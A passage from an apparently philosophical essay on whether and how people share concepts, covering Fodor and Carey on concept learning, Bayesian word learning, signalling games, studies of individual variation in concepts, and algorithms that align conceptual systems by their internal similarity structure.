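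But having the same variables doesn't guarantee having the same content, even for people in one place. A variable that records whether a rabbit is present always has the same value as one that records whether attached rabbit parts are present, so the two are equivalent under both theories. The theorems therefore don't help Quine's linguist decide whether "gavagai" is true of rabbits or of attached rabbit parts.

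People can also share a concept without sharing a variable. Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, so no latent variable in his model sorted the trees he saw into elms and beeches. If he was right about deference, he could still think about elms, because other people's models contained the variable his lacked.

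## How a learner's concepts come to match other people's, and how closely they do

Putnam could rely on other people to tell elms from beeches only because some of them had learned how. The theorems about natural latents and condensation describe what learners would share if they met certain conditions, but they don't explain how children come to share other people's concepts. Some philosophers have doubted that children can learn new concepts at all.

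### Fodor's argument against learning concepts

Jerry Fodor argued in *The Language of Thought* (1975) that nobody learns a primitive concept, meaning one that has no simpler concepts as parts. Niyogi and Snedeker (2005), in *Solutions to Fodor's Puzzle of Concept Acquisition*, record his own summary of the argument thirty years later:

1. To learn a concept, someone has to form hypotheses and test them.
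2. She needs concepts to form the hypotheses, so she cannot learn her primitive concepts in this way.
3. Most everyday concepts are primitive.
4. So nobody learns most everyday concepts.

Suppose a child tries to learn DOG by testing the hypothesis that the things her parents point to are dogs. If DOG is primitive, she can't form the hypothesis without using DOG, so she must already have the concept.

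Most critics attacked the third step, but Fodor came to think he didn't need it. In his later version of the argument, a child learning BACHELOR would have to confirm that it applies to unmarried men. She can consider this hypothesis only if she can think about the property of being an unmarried man. But that is the property of being a bachelor, so in Fodor's view she already has the concept. This version assumes that anyone who can think about a property has the concept of it, which is doubtful if people can think of one thing in different ways. For example, a chemist might know all about H2O without having the everyday concept WATER.

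Deigan (2021), in *Don't Trust Fodor's Guide in Monte Carlo*, replies that learning by hypothesis testing need not be circular. Having a concept means being able to think certain thoughts, and people sometimes do by luck what they don't yet have the ability to do, as when a novice hits the bullseye. If the mind generates hypotheses partly at random, a child might hit on one about dogs before she can think about dogs at will, and testing it could then give her that ability.

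Fodor allowed that experience might trigger a concept without providing evidence for any hypothesis, much as a duckling becomes attached to the first moving thing it sees. So he did not conclude that all concepts are innate, but he refused to call this process learning.

At the same symposium, the psychologist Jean Mandler argued that infants can't take the first step, because they don't yet have concepts in which to state a hypothesis. She thinks they notice patterns in what they see and redescribe them in a simpler form, using about sixteen innate notions of space and motion. Infants first think of an animal as something that starts moving by itself, moves rhythmically and reacts to other things from a distance. On this account, they acquire the concept ANIMAL before DOG. Infants everywhere also begin with much the same concepts, because they start from the same innate notions and attend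 to the same kinds of movement.

### Bootstrapping

The psychologist Susan Carey agrees with Fodor that most concepts expressed by single words are primitive. Carey (2011), in *Precis of the origin of concepts*, argues that nobody could express the meanings of words such as "cause", "seven" or "gold" in terms of perceptual features. She thinks infants start with a richer stock of primitives, including OBJECT, AGENT, GOAL and CAUSE, but that children can add new ones.

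Carey (2014) replies to Fodor in *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought*, denying that all learning consists of testing hypotheses. An animal that feels sick some time after eating a new food will avoid that food from then on. It has learned from relevant evidence without comparing hypotheses. She also denies that every new concept must be a logical combination of old ones.

Harder cases need what Susan Carey calls Quinean bootstrapping. Her main example, from *The Origin of Concepts* (2009), is counting. A two-year-old can recite "one, two, three, four" much as she recites a nursery rhyme. The words are placeholders that have an order but do not yet stand for numbers. Over the next year or more, the child learns what "one" means, then "two", then "three", with the help of an innate ability to keep track of a few objects at once. She then notices that moving one word along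 the list corresponds to adding one object, and extends this to the rest of the list. "Seven" now stands for exactly seven, although she could not have defined SEVEN from the concepts she started with.

Georges Rey objects that the last step is an induction, so it faces Goodman's puzzle about "grue". A number system that starts again after ten would fit everything the child has seen of small sets. Rey thinks that a child who settles on the ordinary numbers must already have been able to represent them. In his terms, she possessed the concept all along and has only now made it manifest, or available for use in thought. Carey answers that possession in this sense is empty, because everyone agrees that people have the potential for the concepts they end up with. She aims to explain how children reach their conclusion, not to justify it. That distinction is fair, but she still needs to explain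 why children generalise in the same way as each other.

On Fodor's view, people share SEVEN because they inherit the same potential and similar experiences trigger it, while on Carey's they share it partly because their communities taught them the same kind of counting list. The Pirahã of the Amazon have no words for exact numbers. Michael Frank, Daniel Everett and colleagues found in 2008 that Pirahã adults could match the number of objects in a set they could see, but made mistakes when they had to remember it. Carey points out that many people never acquire some scientific concepts despite years of teaching, so bootstrapping doesn't guarantee that a learner will end up with her teachers' concepts.

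### Three dalmatians

A child who has both DOG and DALMATIAN still has to find out which of them other people express with a new word. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, propose that she weighs the possible meanings by how well each one predicts the examples she has heard. If speakers pick their examples at random from everything the word is true of, the probability of hearing a particular series of *n* examples *X* under hypothesis *h* is

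P(*X* | *h*) = (1 / size of *h*)ⁿ

provided that *h* includes all the examples, and 0 otherwise. This is the size principle. It favours the smallest category that covers the examples, and favours it more strongly with each new example.

Suppose the child knows of 50 dogs, 5 of which are dalmatians, and someone uses the word "fep" for a dalmatian:

| Examples, all dalmatians | If "fep" means dalmatian | If "fep" means dog | Likelihood ratio |
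|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1/5 = 0.2 | 1/50 = 0.02 | 10 to 1 |
| Three | (1/5)³ = 0.008 | (1/50)³ = 0.000008 | 1,000 to 1 |

She also has expectations about what words tend to mean. If she starts out thinking that "fep" is 20 times as likely to mean dog as dalmatian, then after one example she should still favour dog by 2 to 1. After three, she should favour dalmatian by 50 to 1. The probability that a poodle is a fep has fallen from about 67% to 2%, although no example has ruled out the meaning "dog". If the word meant dogs in general, it would be a suspicious coincidence for all three examples to be dalmatians.

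Xu and Tenenbaum first tested 22 university students, who saw photographs of one or three objects with a made-up name and picked out others with the same name from 24 pictures. After seeing one dalmatian, green pepper or yellow truck, they chose 76% of the other dogs, peppers or trucks. After seeing three dalmatians, or three equally similar peppers or trucks, they chose only 16%. When the three examples were different animals, the students widened the category and chose 87% of the remaining animals. The results for vegetables and vehicles were similar.

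Three- and four-year-olds showed the same pattern, but less sharply. In one experiment, some children heard one object named three times and others heard three similar objects named once each. The first group extended the word to 40% of the objects at the level of dogs or peppers, and the second group to only 6%. Both groups heard the word three times, so the children were not just counting how often it went with a certain appearance.

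In 2011, John Spencer and colleagues cast doubt on the effect when they found that it disappeared if participants saw the three examples one after another instead of together. Molly Lewis and Michael Frank, in *Still Suspicious* (2018), reproduced both sets of results and traced the difference to the order of the trials, not the timing of the examples. The effect appears to be real, but it depends on what participants think the experimenter is doing. That fits the theory fairly well, since the size principle applies only if the examples are a fair sample. A child shown three dalmatians by someone who owns nothing else learns little about what "fep" means.

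The calculation also depends on which meanings the child considers. Xu and Tenenbaum give zero probability to bizarre ones, such as things that are dogs until next Monday and cats afterwards. They have to exclude most of the logically possible meanings, because if every set of objects were an equally likely meaning, the size principle would always select the set containing only the examples so far, and the child would never apply the word to anything new. So their theory explains how a child chooses among categories that she and the speaker both find natural, but not why they find the same ones natural. The difference between adults and children suggests that people learn some of their expectations about which meanings are likely along with their language.

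### Signals without a teacher

The child learns from speakers who already agree. David Lewis, in *Convention* (1969), asked how a signal could acquire a meaning when nobody had agreed on anything. Imagine a scout on a hill who can see whether a shoal is in the north bay or the south bay, and a boat's crew who can't. The scout raises a red flag or a blue one, and the crew sails to one of the bays. Both benefit if the boat reaches the fish. If the shoal is equally often in each bay, they succeed this often:

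| Scout's plan | Crew sails north on red, south on blue | Crew sails south on red, north on blue | Crew always sails to the same bay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red for north, blue for south | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Blue for north, red for south | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Always the same flag | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Two combinations of plans always succeed. Nothing about the flags favours one over the other, but once the scout and crew are following one, neither gains by changing plan unless the other does too. Lewis called such a combination a signalling system.

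The philosopher Brian Skyrms showed that the players can arrive at a shared code through very simple learning. Suppose the scout has an urn for each bay, each holding one red and one blue ball, and draws a ball to choose a flag. The crew has an urn for each flag, each holding one ball marked "north" and one marked "south", and draws a ball to choose a bay. After every success, each side returns the ball it drew and adds another like it.

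At first they succeed half the time. Suppose that in the first round the shoal is in the north, the scout raises red and the crew sails north. The next time the shoal is in the north, their chance of success is (2/3 × 2/3) + (1/3 × 1/2), or about 61%. When it is in the south, their chance falls to about 42%, because the crew now tends to sail north on seeing red. The average is about 51%, barely better than before. But small gains accumulate, and in 2009 Skyrms, Raffaele Argiento, Robin Pemantle and Stanislav Volkov proved that players of this game will almost certainly end up with one of the two perfect systems.

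The proof does not extend to every game. If the shoal is in the north nine times out of ten, a crew that always sails north does well even if it ignores the flags, and the players may never learn to signal. With three bays and three flags, they sometimes get stuck using one flag for two bays, as happened in roughly a tenth of the runs in Jeffrey Barrett's simulations.

The game also starts with the world already divided into a north bay and a south bay. In more complex games, the players have to decide which situations to group under one signal, and their common interest determines which groupings benefit them. If the crew sells its whole catch in one market, a flag for "something to catch" could cover both whales and cod. As with Millikan's frog food, the resulting category reflects what its users need.

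### A fixed point between two minds

Massimo Warglien and Peter Gärdenfors consider people who start with different concepts and adjust them in conversation. In *Semantics, conceptual spaces, and the meeting of minds* (2013), they treat a mind as a space whose dimensions are qualities such as hue or size, and a concept as a convex region of it. A region is convex if it contains everything between any two of its points. Convexity lets a listener take the middle of the region as a typical example of the concept, which could fail with a ring-shaped region because its middle lies outside the region.

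Their proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. Conversation maps each pair of interpretations, the speaker's and the listener's, to an updated pair. If the set of possible pairs is convex and bounded and includes its boundary, and if small differences in interpretation lead only to small differences in response, then there is at least one fixed point, a pair that further conversation would not change.

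In an invented example, Dana and Eli are discussing the age at which people become old. When Eli's threshold is *x*, Dana moves hers to *x*/2 + 40, and when Dana's is *y*, Eli moves his to *y*/2 + 25. If Eli starts at 40, Dana moves to 60, Eli to 55, Dana to 67.5 and Eli to 58.75. They approach a fixed point, with Dana's threshold at 70 and Eli's at 60, where neither would move any further but they would still disagree about whether a man of 65 is old. The theorem guarantees an interpretation that is stable for both people, which may be enough for their conversation. It doesn't guarantee that their concepts will be identical, that there is only one fixed point, or that talking will lead people to one.

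These conditions do not refer to the things people are classifying. If Dana and Eli each adopted the other's last threshold, any age from 0 to 100 could be a fixed point, and where they settled would depend on where they began. Two whalemen could likewise reach a stable agreement on a region of shapes and habitats that includes both whales and cod, whatever the animals' anatomy. The world could still influence the result if failed predictions made people revise their concepts, but the theorem does not include that effect.

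### Agreement from shared perception

People may also agree because they perceive things alike. A study of artificial agents illustrates this, though it does not test the fixed-point theorem. In *Lexical Consensus*, Vera (2026) taught agents to apply words from Lewis Carroll, such as "slithy" and "vorpal", to photographs. All the agents received the photographs through the same fixed vision model, DINOv2, which turned each photograph into a list of numbers.

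An agent saw five examples of each word and then had to choose among three words for a new photograph, so guessing would be right a third of the time. When each word covered one category, such as frogs, the simplest learner was right 94% of the time. When a word covered two categories, accuracy was 85% for pairs that the vision model placed close together and 53% for those it placed furthest apart.

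A second experiment compared this visual distance with distance in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. Accuracy was 88% for pairs that were close visually but far apart in WordNet, and 82% for pairs that were far apart visually but close in WordNet. The gap is modest, but once Vera accounted for visual distance, distance in WordNet made no detectable difference. If the vision model placed whales nearer to sharks than to cows, agents like these would presumably find a word for whales and sharks easier to learn, and might all agree on it, regardless of how the animals are related.

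Agents that shared a vision model but had learned from entirely different photographs were unanimous about 93% of new photographs without communicating. When they could compare answers and learn from the majority, this rose to 98%, and their internal representations of the words hardly changed. Most of the agreement therefore came from the shared vision model. The words were so easy that communication could improve agreement only a little, so the experiment doesn't show what communication could do for agents that perceive things differently.

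### How many kinds of finch

People's conceptions of common things vary a good deal, even though people also have similar senses and talk to each other constantly. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, asked 1,799 Americans questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. Each person judged 36 pairs against a single target, either one of ten animals or one of ten politicians, and saw every pair twice. People gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases, but two people picked at random agreed only about half the time.

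The researchers then sorted people into groups with similar patterns of answers. Their statistical method adds a group only if it explains the answers better than inconsistency would. They found 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. They concluded that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty variants of meaning, using a technique that ecologists developed to estimate how many species they have missed. Two random people had a 14% to 70% chance of belonging to the same group, depending on the animal, and a 13% to 33% chance, depending on the politician.

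People were mostly unaware of this. Participants also guessed how many people out of 100 would give the same answer as they did. They tended to say about two thirds, whether the true figure was close to zero or as high as 80%. Their guesses didn't rise much until actual agreement was above 80%.

In a second experiment, 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions about features, such as whether a finch is smart, and the number of groups was similar. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people were divided on whether seals are graceful. Some of this disagreement may be about what "graceful" means rather than about seals. The similarity judgments have a related weakness, since two people who know the same facts about penguins may disagree on whether a penguin is more like a chicken or a whale because one is thinking of ancestry and the other of life in the sea.

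### Measuring personal definitions

In *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, Durstewitz and Buehler (2026) asked 125 people to write one sentence, in their own words, about each of nine concepts, such as PLANT, JACKET and CHESS. Most of the participants were young and not native speakers of English. A language model converted each sentence into a sentence embedding, which is a list of numbers, or vector. Sentences with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions.

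Two measures summarise the results for each concept. Sharedness is 1 minus the average distance between two people's definitions. Idiosyncrasy is the proportion of the variation in these distances that comes from some people's definitions being consistently far from, or close to, everyone else's.

| | Broad | Middle | Narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Natural** | Plant 0.787 | Flower 0.814 | Rose 0.846 |
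| **Made by people** | Clothing 0.809 | Jacket 0.847 | Blazer 0.833 |
| **Social** | Game 0.789 | Board game 0.815 | Chess 0.822 |

In each row of the sharedness figures, people differed most about the broadest concept, and there was no sign that they agreed more about natural kinds. A score of 0.8 does not mean that people share 80% of a concept, since one person's definition of a rose and another's definition of a jacket would still score about 0.67 on average. Definitions of a rose and a flower would score about 0.80, slightly higher than two people's definitions of a plant.

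Idiosyncrasy ranged from 0.646 for GAME to 0.725 for JACKET. Durstewitz and Buehler take this to support the idea that individuals have stable conceptions of their own. But each person defined each concept only once, so the measure can't distinguish someone with an unusual conception from someone who happened to write an unusual sentence.

A better test is whether a person's definition of a concept predicts their other judgments about it. Participants also chose which of two descriptions better matched their understanding of a concept, for example whether a plant is more like a tall oak in a forest or a small orchid in a pot. The researchers predicted that each person would choose the description whose embedding was closer to that of their own definition. These predictions were right 63.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People who answered the same question twice gave the same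 answer 89.3% of the time, so no prediction could do much better than that.

Most of this success did not depend on whose definition was used. When the researchers used another participant's definition, they were still right 60.6% of the time, a statistically reliable but small drop of 2.4 percentage points. Many questions also had one popular answer, and the published counts imply that always predicting the popular answer would have been right 72% of the time. The definitions therefore reveal a little about what is personal in someone's conception, but more about what people share.

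### Concrete and abstract words

Differences between people also appear in brain activity. In *Idiosyncratic Tower of Babel* (2021), Xiaosha Wang and Yanchao Bi compared 20 adults' responses to 90 words, using brain scans and ratings of how the words were related. On both measures, people differed more about abstract words than about concrete ones. Wang and Bi connect this with how people learn the words. Everyone can check their conception of a hammer against actual hammers, but people learn a word like "justice" mostly from other words, and the words they hear vary from person to person.

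Durstewitz and Buehler cite a 2025 brain-imaging study by Matteo Visconti di Oleggio Castello and colleagues, in which social concepts accounted for a disproportionate share of the differences between people. Durstewitz and Buehler's own results do not show this pattern clearly, but games and chess are much more concrete than justice.

Experts sometimes disagree about abstract words too. *Everyone knows what science is…until you ask* reports that scientists disagree with one another, and with the public, about many descriptions of science. Someone who defers to scientists about what science is may therefore find that they share no single conception of it.

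### Different concepts or different conceptions

Marti and colleagues call their groups different concepts and conclude that most people we meet do not share our concepts. Durstewitz and Buehler assume that a word expresses the same concept for all their participants, who differ only in their private understanding of it. Neither study tests whether its way of describing the results is correct.

An externalist can accept all these measurements and say that people differ only in their conceptions. This reading is attractive for politicians' names. The method found up to 19 groups for a single name, but hardly anyone would conclude that Americans are thinking about 19 different people. An externalist will say that people with different ideas of finches are, in the same way, thinking about the same birds. This is harder to argue for GAME, which has no hidden nature and no obvious experts, though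 Burge would say that an individual can still be wrong by the standard of the community's usage.

An internalist can reply that reference is only one part of content, and that these studies measure the other part, which Block's theory calls the internal factor. The findings are still a problem for internalists whose view requires people to share exactly the same internal factor. A few dozen questions were enough to separate people into groups, and more questions would probably divide them further. The findings help internalists who require only similarity, because they provide a rough measure of how similar people are.

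None of the results decides between the two readings, partly because the tasks mostly don't measure extension. Hampton compares people's usual grasp of a concept to a description of London that gives its centre and rough size but not its boundary. Someone who thinks of oaks and someone who thinks of orchids have different ideas of a typical plant, but they may agree on exactly which things are plants. *Avoiding Conflict* discusses the philosopher Diego Marconi's related distinction between knowing how words relate to one another and being able to apply them to things. Some brain injuries damage one ability but not the other, so similarity ratings may be a poor guide to how people apply a word.

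Other psychologists have asked people directly what falls under a concept. Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg found in 1978 that people often disagreed about borderline cases. This method comes closer to measuring extension, but an externalist can still say that some of those people were mistaken. The tendency to overestimate agreement does not settle the question either. People may expect others to agree because they assume one standard applies to everyone, or because they seldom find out what others think.

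Researchers would learn more by telling participants that biologists classify an animal differently, or that most speakers use a word differently, and recording who changes their answer and who says they meant something else. The results would show for which words people accept correction from others and for which they keep to their own standard. They would not settle the dispute between Burge and Crane about what the arthritis patient believed before his doctor corrected him, since both expect him to accept the correction.

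## Matching two sets of concepts by their internal relations alone

The studies of finches and plants compared people's conceptions by giving everyone the same words. Suppose instead that we remove the names and know only how similar Joan finds each of her concepts to her others, and how similar John finds his. If that were enough to tell which of John's concepts corresponds to Joan's MUSHROOM, the relations among a person's concepts would fix much of the content that externalists say the world fixes. This would also help conceptual role semantics answer Fodor's complaint that two people's concepts can be similar only if some of their other concepts are already the same.

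In *Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems*, Goldstone and Rogosky (2002) present ABSURDIST, an algorithm that matches concepts between two systems using the similarities among concepts within each system. It shows what an observer could work out from those similarities alone. They do not offer it as a model of how people understand each other.

### How ABSURDIST works

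The algorithm considers every possible pairing of one of Joan's concepts with one of John's. Each pairing has a strength between 0 and 1, which starts near 0.5 and changes in every round according to a net input:

net input = *α* × external support + *β* × internal support − *χ* × competition

Take the pairing of Joan's MUSHROOM with some concept of John's, X.

- **External support** is any outside reason to pair the two, such as a shared label. Setting *α* to 0 leaves only the relations inside each system.
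- **Internal support** comes from comparing distances. The algorithm compares each distance from MUSHROOM to another of Joan's concepts with each distance from X to another of John's. Two distances that differ by *d* contribute e^(−*d*), so equal distances contribute 1 and a difference of 1 contributes about 0.37. The algorithm multiplies each contribution by the current strength of the pairing between the two concepts at the far ends. It then divides the total by one less than the number of concepts in the smaller system.
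- **Competition** is the average strength of the rival pairings, which join MUSHROOM or X to something else.

A positive net input moves a pairing's strength towards 1, and a negative one moves it towards 0. After a fixed number of rounds, usually 4,000, the algorithm accepts every pairing with a strength above 0.55.

Because of the multiplication, pairings support one another. Once FUNGUS and Y look like a good pair, the distance from MUSHROOM to FUNGUS is compared mainly with the distance from X to Y. The algorithm can therefore use the relations among the other concepts to find the right counterpart for each of two concepts in one system, even when those two have exactly the same set of distances to the rest.

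### Four animals by hand

Here are invented distances between four of Joan's concepts, where a larger number means less similar:

| Joan | COD | SHARK | WHALE | COW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **COD** | – | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| **SHARK** | 2 | – | 3 | 6 |
| **WHALE** | 4 | 3 | – | 5 |
| **COW** | 7 | 6 | 5 | – |

John has concepts of the same animals, but we don't know which is which:

| John | W | X | Y | Z |
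|---|---|---|---|---|
| **W** | – | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| **X** | 5 | – | 8 | 6 |
| **Y** | 4 | 8 | – | 2 |
| **Z** | 3 | 6 | 2 | – |

There are 24 ways to match the two sets one to one. For each, we can add up the differences between the matched distances. Matching COD with Y, SHARK with Z, WHALE with W and COW with X gives a total of 1, because the only matched distances that differ are 7 and 8. The next best matching swaps Y and Z and gives a total of 5.

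ABSURDIST starts to move toward the same answer in its first round. Suppose every strength starts at exactly 0.5, *β* is 0.4 and *χ* is 0.6. The internal support for pairing COW with X is 0.63, compared with 0.38 for W, 0.34 for Z and 0.20 for Y. The competition is 0.5 in each case, so the new strengths are 0.48, 0.43, 0.42 and 0.39. All four fall because each pairing starts with equally strong rivals, but the correct one falls least. The correct pairings for Joan's other three concepts also end the round stronger than their rivals, so they count for more in the next round.

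Now suppose that Joan and John both have these distances instead:

| | COD | SHARK | WHALE | COW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **COD** | – | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| **SHARK** | 2 | – | 3 | 5 |
| **WHALE** | 5 | 3 | – | 2 |
| **COW** | 7 | 5 | 2 | – |

Matching each concept with its true counterpart gives a total of 0. Matching Joan's COD with John's COW, her SHARK with his WHALE, her WHALE with his SHARK, and her COW with his COD also gives 0, because the table is the same when we read the animals in reverse order. No algorithm could choose between these two matchings from the distances alone.

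One outside clue, such as Joan and John both saying "cod" when they see a cod, would settle which matching is right. A second kind of relation could also help. If both people think that sharks eat cod, the reversed matching fails, since neither thinks that whales eat cows. *A graph matching algorithm and its application to conceptual system translation* (Feng, Goldstone and Menkov, 2005) extended ABSURDIST to handle several kinds of relation, including directed ones.

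### Noise, size and anchors

To test the algorithm, Goldstone and Rogosky placed points at random on a plane to stand for one person's concepts. They then copied the points and moved each copy slightly to stand for the other person's. They ran each test 1,000 times with no outside clues:

| Noise | Concepts | Every concept matched correctly | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 3 | Under 50% | 17% |
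| 0.3% | 5 | 74% | 0.8% |
| 0.3% | 15 | 92% | Less than one in a trillion |
| 0.6% | 3 | 23% | 17% |
| 0.6% | 15 | 17% | Less than one in a trillion |

At the lower noise level, larger systems are easier to match, even though they have far more possible incorrect matchings, because each concept has more distances to other concepts that help identify it.

Giving the algorithm an anchor, one correct pairing that starts at full strength, helps a great deal. With 15 concepts and 0.6% noise, the algorithm matched 31% of concepts correctly on average without an anchor. If the anchor had improved only its own pairing, the average could have risen to at most 35.6%. It rose much further because the anchor also helped the algorithm match neighbouring concepts.

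With noise under 1%, these systems are probably much more alike than two people's concepts are, given how often participants in Marti and colleagues' study disagreed. The simulations show that concepts can correspond without any of them being identical, which is enough to meet Fodor's objection in principle. They don't show how often real systems are similar enough for this to work.

### Words, pictures and sounds

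Roads and Love (2019), in *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems*, looked for the same kind of structure in real data. They built one system from words that occur together in a large collection of web pages, another from objects that appear together in about 9 million photographs, and a third from sounds that occur together in video clips. They then tested whether, among many possible matchings between words and pictured objects, those that fit the similarities better also paired more concepts correctly. The correlation between fit and accuracy rose from 0.16 with 10 concepts to 0.67 with 30, 0.96 with 100 and 0.98 with 300.

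Swapping similar concepts also reduced the fit less than swapping dissimilar ones. Swapping two concepts from one group, such as two fruits, reduced it by 0.16% on average, while swapping concepts from different groups, such as a fruit and a musical instrument, reduced it by 1.31%. But some wrong matchings fit better than the right one, especially in small systems, so the best fit is not always the right matching. Roads and Love measured how much information the similarities contain and did not try to find the right matching. With 300 concepts, there are more possible matchings than any computer could check one by one. Their main picture system was also built from labels for the objects in each photograph, so it already used human categories, but they found fairly good alignment with a system built from the pixels instead.

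Children learning a new word often know others already, and these can serve as anchors. In *Signatures of cross-modal alignment in children's early concepts*, Aho, Roads and Love (2023) simulated learners who already knew which words went with some objects. Each learner then saw two new objects and two new words, and chose the pairing in which the objects' similarities to known objects best matched the words' similarities to known words. With only 21 known concepts, the learners were right more than 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and they did better if they had acquired concepts in roughly the order that children do. Another type of learner, which picked concepts for their position in the network of similarities, reached up to 90% at the largest size tested, 83 concepts, even when it could use none of the words on the researchers' list of early vocabulary. The results show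 that this information is available to children, but they don't show whether children use it.

### Ninety-three colours

Colours are a good test because people can compare many of them directly. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, collected similarity ratings for 93 colours from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 who were colour-blind, mostly red-green. Nobody rated more than 162 of the 4,371 possible pairs, so the researchers pooled the ratings in groups of 128 people. They then matched the groups without telling the algorithm which colour was which, and averaged the results over 20 random pairs of groups:

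| Groups compared | Correct colour is the best match | Correct colour is in the best five |
|---|---|---|
| Typical with typical | 51% | 94% |
| Colour-blind with colour-blind | 57% | 95% |
| Typical with colour-blind | 3.8% | 11.7% |
| Chance | 1.1% | 5.4% |

Within each type of vision, most errors matched a colour with a similar one. This suggests that human colour similarities don't have the kind of symmetry that prevented the matching of the four animals. If swapping reds and greens left all the similarities unchanged, the algorithm should often have matched colours with their opposites.

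Two systems can agree broadly about what is similar and still differ too much in detail to be matched. The ratings of the two types had a fairly high correlation of 0.66, but the algorithm failed to match them. An earlier study, *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2024), compared typical viewers with other systems. A standard mathematical model of colour had a correlation of 0.71 with the viewers' ratings, but the algorithm matched only 4.3% of its colours correctly. GPT-4, a language model from 2023 that received the colours as written codes, had a correlation of 0.77, and the algorithm matched 91.4% correctly.

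A successful match does not show that two people have the same experiences. Allen, in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, points out that a language model can match our judgments of colour similarity, but this doesn't imply that the model consciously experiences colour. Kawakita and colleagues agree that matching structure is necessary but not sufficient for having the same experiences. Bosten and Franklin (2025), in *Do color similarity judgments vary with age*, go further and question whether such judgments reveal anything about the quality of experience.

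### Matching without pairs in AI models

Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match!*, tried to match models trained on images with models trained on text. With ten categories, such as cats and aeroplanes, they could check all 3.6 million matchings, and most pairs of models did better than chance. In a harder test, they automatically sorted unlabelled photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection, into ten clusters and matched the clusters to ten words. The best of six combinations of models labelled 51.1% of the photographs correctly and the worst 26.8%, compared with 10% for guessing.

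For larger numbers of categories, Schnaus and colleagues tested only sets chosen because the two models already arranged them alike, and accuracy still fell as the sets grew. This is compatible with Roads and Love's finding that size helps. More categories provide more information, but they also include finer distinctions on which the models may disagree, and they make the search for the best matching much harder. Schnaus and colleagues add that symmetry can leave several matchings equally good, and that some concepts, such as freedom of speech, may have no counterpart in pictures.

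Text models are easier to match with each other. Different text embedding models usually turn the same passage into different lists of numbers, which we can't compare directly. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a translator between pairs of these models, using a million passages for each model and no passage in common. The translator learns to produce lists that a second network can't distinguish from the target model's own, to preserve the similarities between passages, and to recover the original list when it translates back.

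In the main test, the translated list had to be closer to the target model's list for the same passage than to its lists for 8,191 others. The translations met this standard 82% to 100% of the time, depending on the models. Some pairs of models were so alike that they needed no translation, but the method also worked for pairs that scored 0% without it. On medical records, which differed from the training passages, results ranged from 1% to 100%. Jha and colleagues kept the best of several training runs because training was unstable. They take their results to support a strong form of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that separately trained models converge on a shared representation.

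### Newman's objection

All these methods match one representation with another. Goldstone and Rogosky acknowledge that ABSURDIST doesn't connect either person's concepts to the world, but they suggest extending it to match concepts with physically measurable things. If that worked, the relations among concepts might also fix what the concepts refer to.

The mathematician Max Newman raised a general objection to this idea in 1928. Bertrand Russell had argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that we know only the structure of the physical world beyond our perceptions, not the nature of the things or relations that have it. Newman replied that any collection of things has any given structure, provided there are the right number of them. So if we know only that some relation with a certain structure holds among them, we know almost nothing except how many there are. Russell admitted in a letter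 that Newman was right.

Four teaspoons show why. Call them A, B, C and D, and define a "distance" that is 2 for A and B, 4 for A and C, and so on through Joan's first table. This is a relation in the logician's sense, since it assigns a number to every pair. The teaspoons now have exactly the structure of Joan's four concepts, so structure alone can't make her concepts about animals and not about teaspoons. (Putnam's permutation argument uses the same freedom to choose relations.)

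The objection arises when one side of the match is the world. It does not affect the matching of Joan's concepts with John's, because their own judgments of similarity determine which relation to use on each side. The usual reply is to allow only some relations, such as those that mark real similarities or have causal effects, which excludes the teaspoons' "distance". Rudolf Carnap made a proposal of this kind in 1928, and Lewis's natural properties can be used to restrict the relations in the same way.

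But several real relations remain, and they can produce different matchings. Suppose we match Joan's first table to the animals' distances by descent. Whales and cows are the closest pair (say, a distance of 2), cod are further from both (5), and sharks are furthest from the other three (6). The ordinary matching, in which COD goes with cod and so on, gives a total difference of 13. The best matchings give only 5, and they pair COW with sharks, WHALE with cod, and COD and SHARK with whales and cows in either order. Descent is as real a relation as any in biology, but nobody would conclude that Joan's concept COW is about sharks.

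Resemblance in shape and habitat would presumably give the ordinary matching. We could justify using this resemblance by saying that Joan's judgments of similarity respond to shape and habitat. They probably do, but this justification relies on her causal contact with animals, which is what externalists say fixes reference.

### A counterpart is not yet a referent

The experiments also depend on the world because the researchers could tell which pictures and words were correctly matched only by already knowing what they were about. Roads and Love expect the two systems to match because both derive from a shared reality. If so, a good match is evidence of a common source, but it does not make either system about that source. Oscar's concept of water and his twin's are counterparts too, but on Putnam's view they refer to different substances.

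Aho and colleagues describe a child who hears a television documentary about okapis without seeing the screen. She already knows zebras and giraffes, and the descriptions make okapis sound like zebras. Later, at the zoo, she sees an unfamiliar animal that looks a little like both and works out that it is probably an okapi. She has identified the right animal from a few anchored concepts and the similarities between them. But if she had picked out a tapir instead, we would say she was wrong about which animal was an okapi. That judgment makes sense only if her word already referred to okapis. Kripke's account implies that it did, because she got the word from the documentary.

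## What happens to a concept when the model behind it is replaced

The child at the zoo could correct her ideas about okapis and go on using the same word. A change of theory is a harder test, because it can split or remove the categories people think with. If a thinker's model fixes the content of her concepts, a new model gives her new concepts, even if she keeps the old words. If the world fixes that content, a concept can survive the change, as long as the world contains something for it to be about.

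### Newton's mass

In Newton's mechanics, a body's mass is the same at every speed, and mass times velocity gives its momentum. In Einstein's special relativity, no single quantity has both properties. Rest mass is the same at every speed, but multiplied by velocity it gives the wrong momentum for fast bodies. Relativistic mass, which also includes the energy of motion, gives the right momentum but increases with speed.

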